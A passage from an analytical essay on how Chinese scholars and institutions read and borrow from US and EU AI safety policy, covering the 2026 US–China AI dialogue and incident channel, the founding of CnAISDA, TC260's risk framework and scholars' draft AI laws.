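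In June 2026, Chinese members of the project published five papers together as *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("The development, use and governance of AI in China and the United States") (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). Xiao Qian's paper, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, comes closest to judging American motives. Xiao writes that US policy has gradually moved from "innovation governance" (创新治理) to "strategic competition" (战略竞争), and that talk of winning the AI race now dominates the American debate. But Xiao also reports from the meetings that Chinese and American experts have very similar worries about where AI is heading.

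Xiao therefore credits American experts with sincere concern but describes US government policy mainly as competition. The report of similar worries is first-hand, but the sample is unusual, because Americans who spend years discussing AI risk with Chinese scholars are probably more worried about it, and more willing to cooperate, than most of the officials who write executive orders.

The other four authors say less about motive, and not all of them share Xiao's emphasis. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University thinks the United States relies on a few large companies for technical breakthroughs and hopes to turn its lead into de facto global standards. This resembles the hegemony reading, except that the standards would come from successful products rather than law. Lu calls the American and Chinese paths rational choices under different conditions, without ranking them.

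Qi Haotian of Peking University treats some American rules as real constraints. One is a Pentagon directive requiring that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, which Qi considers similar in spirit to China's own position on military AI. Qi doesn't conclude from this that the two militaries can trust each other. In a classic security dilemma, two countries that only want to be safe frighten each other into arming. Qi thinks the present situation is worse, because China and the United States both want technology to change the balance in their favour.

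Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua sees Trump's wish to look like a "peace president" (和平总统) as an opening for agreements on military AI. His argument requires only that Trump want credit for a deal, not that he fear AI. This is a useful corrective to the debate about sincerity, because a government can make and keep an agreement for reasons that have little to do with the danger it addresses. But such an agreement may not last once the leader who wanted the credit leaves office.

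Several of the proposals are designed to work without trust. Qi wants a channel that would only establish whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading, and would leave blame for later. Each message would follow a minimum template: the time of the event, the sectors affected, how confident the sender is about the cause, any signs of disguise, and the steps taken to contain it. The other government could check these details against its own data instead of relying on the sender's word.

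Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, applies the idea to fake videos, which can set off a diplomatic crisis before anyone has checked them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took almost twelve hours to decode one of Khrushchev's letters, and the two governments set up a hotline the next year. Dong argues that the hotline gave leaders a few hours before they had to react, though it settled none of their disputes.

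### Xiao's case for official talks

Xiao made a more hopeful argument for foreign readers in the *Foreign Policy* essay of 31 August 2026, which Tsinghua posted in Chinese three days later. Xiao counts Trump's June order and memorandum as signs that Washington increasingly recognises AI safety as a strategic issue, but does not discuss the tiered and perhaps bloc-based access that the Fudan researchers saw in them.

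The essay is also more generous than what Xiao had written for Chinese readers. In March, in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026), a collection on the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, Xiao explained the British and American turn from "AI safety" to "AI security" by domestic policy logic, not hostility to China. But Xiao thought the turn had weakened global cooperation, because talks become harder once national security dominates the discussion. By August, Xiao was describing two documents that put AI safety "firmly within a national security framework" as part of an encouraging trend. Xiao may have changed position because the June order added real tests, or may have chosen a friendlier tone for readers in Washington, but the two texts aren't enough to tell which.

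Translation also makes the agreement look closer. The English essay describes the June documents as about "AI security", while the Chinese version describes the order as about AI *anquan* and uses the same word for the safety on which the two countries are said to converge. In March, Xiao had avoided this overlap by translating "AI security" as 安全化, or "securitisation", a scholarly term for turning an issue into a matter of national security.

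Xiao acknowledges the mistrust between the two countries. The essay cites Washington's restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, as well as Alibaba's ban on internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in the model. Xiao fears a cycle in which each side answers the other's security measures with its own, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet.

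Xiao takes the agenda's three categories from the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Talks on misuse by criminals and terrorists are the most likely to produce early results, and could lead to voluntary lists of unacceptable cyberattacks. A joint working group on malfunctions could compare testing methods and incident reports. Broader effects, such as those on children and jobs, may be the least politically sensitive topic. Xiao also suggests starting with emergency contact points between agencies and building a fuller crisis mechanism later.

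### What participants are free to say

People who think all American talk of safety is a pretext have little reason to attend 14 rounds of dialogue, and the organisers have little reason to invite them. Those who attend need to believe that some Americans are sincere, or their work has no point. Their centre also does research for the Foreign Ministry and the science and finance ministries, which gives its scholars access to officials but also a reason not to embarrass them.

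Speakers who want dialogue have reason to read Washington generously, while political limits make it safer to criticise Washington than Beijing. The most informative passages are therefore those that neither of these pressures explains. Xiao remarks, for example, that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new talks and so left the United States to shape much of the discussion. The remark mildly criticises Xiao's own government, and the Chinese version keeps it. The praise for the June order is weaker evidence, because someone arguing for talks would want to offer it anyway.

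A paper's language only partly indicates its intended audience. The June papers are in Chinese, but their authors know that the centre's American partners can easily have them translated. Participants may also hold similar views because they read each other's work. Xiao and Asia Society's undated analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* both describe an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who understand frontier models lack the power to make policy, while the officials who have that power lack the knowledge. Their agreement shows that the idea circulates among specialists on US–China relations, but it doesn't amount to two independent findings.

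### The government talks

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society says the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, mainly because generalist diplomats and security staff had run it, without institutions that could test frontier models or make decisions about them.

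Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart dialogue. China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Asia Society suggests that the American government wasn't ready, though a suspicious Chinese reader could take the omission as indifference.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

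Asia Society had predicted that where each government placed the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. By that test, placing it in trade talks suggests that they see a commercial dispute more than a shared danger. A more ordinary explanation is that the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations Bessent already led. Leaving out the chip controls fits either explanation. It let the two sides discuss accidents without first settling their worst dispute, but it also protected the policy Chinese readers most often cite as proof of American rivalry.

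Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit that week, the leaders approved the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round due in November. Chinese scholars had recommended something similar, but Washington made the formal proposal and the idea was already common among specialists, so it is hard to credit the unofficial dialogue with the result. Accepting the channel required little of either government, so it is weak evidence of how much either fears AI. Regular and honest use of the channel would be stronger evidence.

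The two governments described one part of the meeting differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry told reporters that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (尊重美方的提法), but used the usual Chinese term for AI in its answer. Chinese diplomats avoided endorsing or criticising the American choice, as they had with Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025.

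On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It also recalled that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even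 as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round planned for November. The leaders' choices give Chinese experts fairly direct evidence about Trump. He accepted an alert channel and a principle on military decisions, neither of which slows American companies, and he resisted rules that might. Xiao distinguishes between worried experts and a competitive government, which fits this record well but leaves out the limited concern about accidents that an alert channel implies.

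## What China copied and what it built

While diplomats and scholars argued about Western frontier rules, Chinese laboratories, standards committees and law professors borrowed from them. This borrowing is useful evidence because a laboratory that adopts a foreign test, unlike a scholar who praises it in an essay, has to work with it. But copying a rule shows only that it looked useful to the people who copied it, not what they thought of the motives behind it.

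Su and Shen, for instance, thought the EU wanted to set the world's rules, and recommended that China seek a Brussels effect of its own. Export controls may become a starker example of China copying a policy whose motives it distrusts. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) notes press reports from July that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its most advanced AI models. If Beijing goes ahead, it will be copying a kind of policy it has condemned for years, but that would not suggest it now considers the American controls well meant.

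Copying is better evidence of whether the copier believes the danger is real. A laboratory that thought Americans had made up the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons would have little reason to test for it, other than to impress foreigners.

Similarity alone is weak evidence that one government borrowed its rules from another, because both may be regulating similar models or have read the same scientists. An explicit acknowledgment, shared wording or use of the same software is much stronger evidence.

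### How CnAISDA came about

A year after Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes, China had no official counterpart. In October 2024, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by Elmgren and Guest for IAPS, identified Chinese bodies that did similar work. It recommended CAICT for evaluations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, the committee TC260 for standards, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for international cooperation. CAICT's testing platform checked models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It apparently also checked whether their output contained "appeals for rights", which has more to do with fears of an AI takeover.

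*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents. It reports that the British and American AI safety institutes motivated a small group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek a counterpart. At the Beijing academy's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea when responding to comments by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark. That month Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that used a slightly different name. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded their own institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute.

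China officially presented CnAISDA in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit. The summit's list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its eight members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also belongs to the industry ministry. The new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are not members, although Zeng, who directs the Beijing one, is among CnAISDA's experts.

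The foreign influence on CnAISDA is well documented. In their launch text, its founders point to other countries' safety institutes and their work on evaluation, research and standards. That work is close to what Britain planned for its own institute in 2023. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, also publicly presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of these institutes.

CnAISDA's founders mainly copied the role of institutes such as Britain's, not their powers. Britain's institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff, while Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though some of its members did. Fu wrote that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, later confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers'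 *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Neither statement gave CnAISDA authority over any developer. The coalition form, which Canada, France and India had also chosen, meant Beijing did not have to pick one of the rival bids.

### A seat at the table or fear of the models

China's wish to join international discussions of AI safety explains most of CnAISDA's design. CnAISDA made its debut abroad, three months after the institutes' network held its first meeting without China. Its website was only in English, and it described its job as representing China in dialogue with foreign institutes. The word order in its name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

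Domestic concern about AI risk better explains what the founders did. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng had all warned of extreme risks for years before there was a seat to win. The launch text also calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for warnings about systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Such language was no longer common, and when France and India announced their institutes that January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control. If the founders had wanted only admission, they could have copied the milder version.

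The text is not conclusive, because the founders handed it out to foreigners in Paris. Its English and Chinese versions also differ slightly. In the English version, the founders want to "set early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems, which implies a limit that a developer could be shown to have crossed. In the Chinese version, they call only for early warning (进行预警). But the Chinese version keeps the words "catastrophic" and "existential", so the founders did not reserve the alarming language for foreign readers.

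The two explanations probably apply to different people. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts are genuinely concerned, but that the government backed them mainly to take part in global discussions. If the government had been as worried as the experts, it would probably have given someone the power to inspect frontier models before release. Many observers had expected it to do so after the party's Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024. A year later, AI Frontiers described what Beijing had created so far as more of an engagement platform.

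CnAISDA had become more active by July 2026, when it organised the closed-door discussion of evaluation and standards that Tsinghua's CISS co-hosted. Tsinghua AIIG reported that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain and the United States. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing of frontier models and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of risk. CnAISDA had therefore got some of the network's countries to listen to it, but it had not become a member.

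Two American analysts who attended that month's World AI Conference formed different impressions of AI safety work within China. Paul Triolo saw a maturing division of labour, in which Shanghai builds the testing tools and Beijing institutes define which risks to test for. He thought China had settled the question of whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" still meant security and control of information, and found that loss of control was largely absent from laboratories' priorities. Both accounts can be right, since Triolo mainly describes the evaluators and Graylin the regulators and developers. Triolo himself found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most capable evaluator, could legally demand a rival's model before release.

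Senior officials have begun to call for more controls on AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen is in charge of counter-espionage, so by AI risks he may mean foreign threats at least as much as runaway models. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

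Beijing moved much faster on the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The organisation is based in Shanghai, has no major Western democracy among its members, and concentrates on training and computing infrastructure for developing countries. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. CnAISDA, by contrast, showed no sign of a legal mandate 21 months after its launch. The difference supports the view that the government cares more about its place in global governance than about testing models, although a treaty with willing partners is also easier to arrange than a regulator with which ministries would have to share power.

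Judged as a costly signal, CnAISDA is only slightly stronger evidence of concern than China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, because it restricts no Chinese company and requires little of the state.

### Borrowed tests, promises and risk lists

Engineers have borrowed more directly than diplomats. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published tests of frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, and the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute. The laboratory's evaluation platform, OpenCompass, includes TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test by researchers at Oxford and OpenAI. The laboratory clearly thought these tools were competent, but it didn't have to trust the British government to use Inspect, because its engineers could check the public code.

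In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely follow those that developers from several countries had made at the Seoul summit that May, which Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. The domestic text let other Chinese companies accept much the same duties without joining a forum organised by foreign governments. Chinese officials may have found the content useful but distrusted the setting, and a domestic text may also just have been easier to arrange.

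Chinese companies' safety promises had little effect at first. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the domestic version that summer under CnAISDA's name. The AI Frontiers article has the same authors as the longer study of CnAISDA, so the two are not independent sources.

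The national AI Safety Governance Framework is harder to classify as copied or original. TC260 issued it in September 2024, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. IAPS describes it as a voluntary framework for managing risks, which include bias, misinformation, cyber risks, easier access to biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over advanced AI. Except for nuclear weapons, every danger that Order 14110 gave as an example for its "dual-use" models has a counterpart in that list. NIST had also issued a voluntary risk framework in January 2023, so TC260 could have borrowed the format.

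This resemblance does not prove copying, because some of the ideas were in China earlier. CAICT published a framework on AI security in 2018, and the science ministry's norms of 2021 also predate Biden's order. Chinese committees may have taken the fears from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton rather than from governments. If so, their lists of dangers show that they respect Hinton's judgement, but are not evidence of how they view the White House.

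In September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Order 14110, TC260 revised the Framework, adding a principle on preventing loss of control and a method for grading risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The EU Act also grades risk, but mainly by what a system is for. TC260 gave these dangers more space after the order was revoked, and in 2026 it added deception and disobedience by models. This suggests that it had not listed the dangers only to keep up with Washington.

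China has included frontier AI risks more readily in voluntary guidance than in requirements for companies. TC260, for example, removed chemical and biological weapons from a later draft of its safety standard, which has more force than voluntary guidance.

### The law that scholars drafted

Chinese law professors have written several complete drafts of a national AI law that can be compared directly with the EU Act. The best known is the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, by Zhou Hui's group. The central mechanism of its second version, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), is a "negative list". Companies would need a licence for any activity on the list and would only have to register activities outside it. The drafters wanted to spare the industry an excessive compliance burden.

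| Question | EU AI Act | Model Law, second version |
|---|---|---|
| How does it sort AI? | Four levels of risk | On or off a negative list |
| What do the riskiest permitted uses require? | Documentation, risk management and a conformity check, often by the provider itself | A government licence |
| What about most other uses? | Few or no duties | Registration |

Both texts concentrate on the most dangerous uses, which fits the advice of the many scholars who wanted China to borrow risk levels from Europe. Their methods, however, are Chinese. Beijing has used negative lists for years to decide which industries foreign investors may enter, and registration resembles what its regulators already require for algorithms. Both texts would also give officials more control before release than EU officials have under the EU Act. The clearest sign of foreign influence on the later third version is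 its whistleblower clause, though the clause's link to California is only Concordia AI's inference.

China also has a domestic model for making AI rules. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses self-driving cars and financial AI to show how Chinese rules grow from local pilots into national standards. Chinese cities are now doing something similar with their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, describes these local laws as exploratory steps toward a future system of AI safety regulation.

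The newest draft, which Zhejiang University published in October 2026, combines specific rights for users with relief for companies. In Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), scholars said the draft responds to complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. European companies made similar complaints before the EU postponed its high-risk rules, but the Chinese complaints are about Chinese rules, so the drafters did not need Europe's example to take them seriously.

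### What became of the official law

None of these drafts is the government's. The State Council, China's cabinet, again included a draft AI law in its 2024 plan as a "preparatory" item for submission to the legislature, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. MLex reported that by May 2025 Wang Hongyu, whose office in the legislature coordinates research on the law, was recommending a "tolerant, cautious and gradual" approach and more work on consensus. The legal publisher Chambers describes in its guide a shift from a comprehensive law to promoting AI's "healthy development" within existing law.

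China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article requires the state to support innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but gives companies no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The guide notes that the government had published no official draft of a comprehensive AI law.

The comprehensive law returned to the agenda in 2026. On 11 May the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. Under the legislature's less definite plan, published the same day, the responsible bodies should research and draft legislation, and deliberation would depend on circumstances. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026) quotes both plans. On 3 November an NDRC official promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according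 to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature ended its session without passing an AI law.

The State Council's plan also includes regulations against "undue extraterritorial jurisdiction" by foreign countries, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Xu and Zhang had proposed blocking rules of this kind in their critique of the EU Act. The regulations are not specific to AI and are probably aimed more at American sanctions than at EU rules.

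### Whether Western retreat slowed China

On the competition reading, a government loosens its rules when its rivals do. If Beijing reasoned this way, Chinese delays should follow Western ones.

| Period | Western event | Chinese event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | EU governments approve the AI Act | State Council again lists a draft AI law |
| January to May 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | Politburo session warns of "unprecedented risks"; Wang Hongyu recommends a gradual approach |
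| September to November 2025 | California enacts SB 53; European Commission proposes delays | TC260 strengthens the Framework |
| May to June 2026 | Trump signs a voluntary frontier order | Official plans promise faster AI legislation |
| July 2026 | EU delays take effect on the 27th | NDRC promises on the 31st to speed up the AI law |

Only the second row gives the idea any support, and it could have other causes. The draft law had already missed its 2024 target before Trump took office. DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same month as the revocation, and Singer and colleagues write that Beijing then gave more priority to AI as a source of growth. Beijing was also wary of burdening the industry before Biden signed his AI order. Three months earlier, in July 2023, regulators completed the generative AI rules after softening the draft to give development equal weight with security.

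The July row suggests the opposite. Four days after the EU postponement took effect, IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported the NDRC's promise to speed up work on an AI law, along with plans for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Politburo had asked for the same three things in April 2025. But a promise is easy to make, and Beijing set no date for this one. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance explains that the EU, by contrast, replaced its old deadlines with new fixed ones after Parliament and the Council rejected a flexible trigger.

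No Chinese source found so far attributes China's delay in passing a general AI law to Western delay or repeal. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences gave Legal Daily domestic reasons for putting specific rules before a general law. He said that small, quick rules have worked, that uses of AI differ so much that a single law might contain only empty principles, and that court cases and local laws will supply experience. He thought the timing of a national law would depend on how well legislators understood the technology, its uses and the existing rules. The news service MLex links the gradual approach to rivalry with the United States, but that is its own explanation, not Wang Hongyu's.

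DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* offers an older explanation, that the Chinese state often puts off sweeping intervention until problems become visible and politically important, as it did with the early internet industry. That habit would make an AI law slow to arrive whatever Washington and Brussels did. Chinese officials could still be watching the West and prefer not to admit it, since they present their rules as a response to Chinese conditions. Scholars have less need for discretion, and *EU AI Act Timeline Revised Again*, by Fudan's Li and Yao (2025), openly mentions American pressure on Europe.

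One Chinese newspaper, Procuratorate Daily, used a decision by a Western company, rather than a government, to argue for earlier legislation. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) opens with OpenAI's decision in August to slow the expansion of its models because of rising risks, and treats the company's worry about its own models as real. It reports an emerging agreement among scholars that China should set rules before things go wrong, without expecting a single comprehensive law at once.
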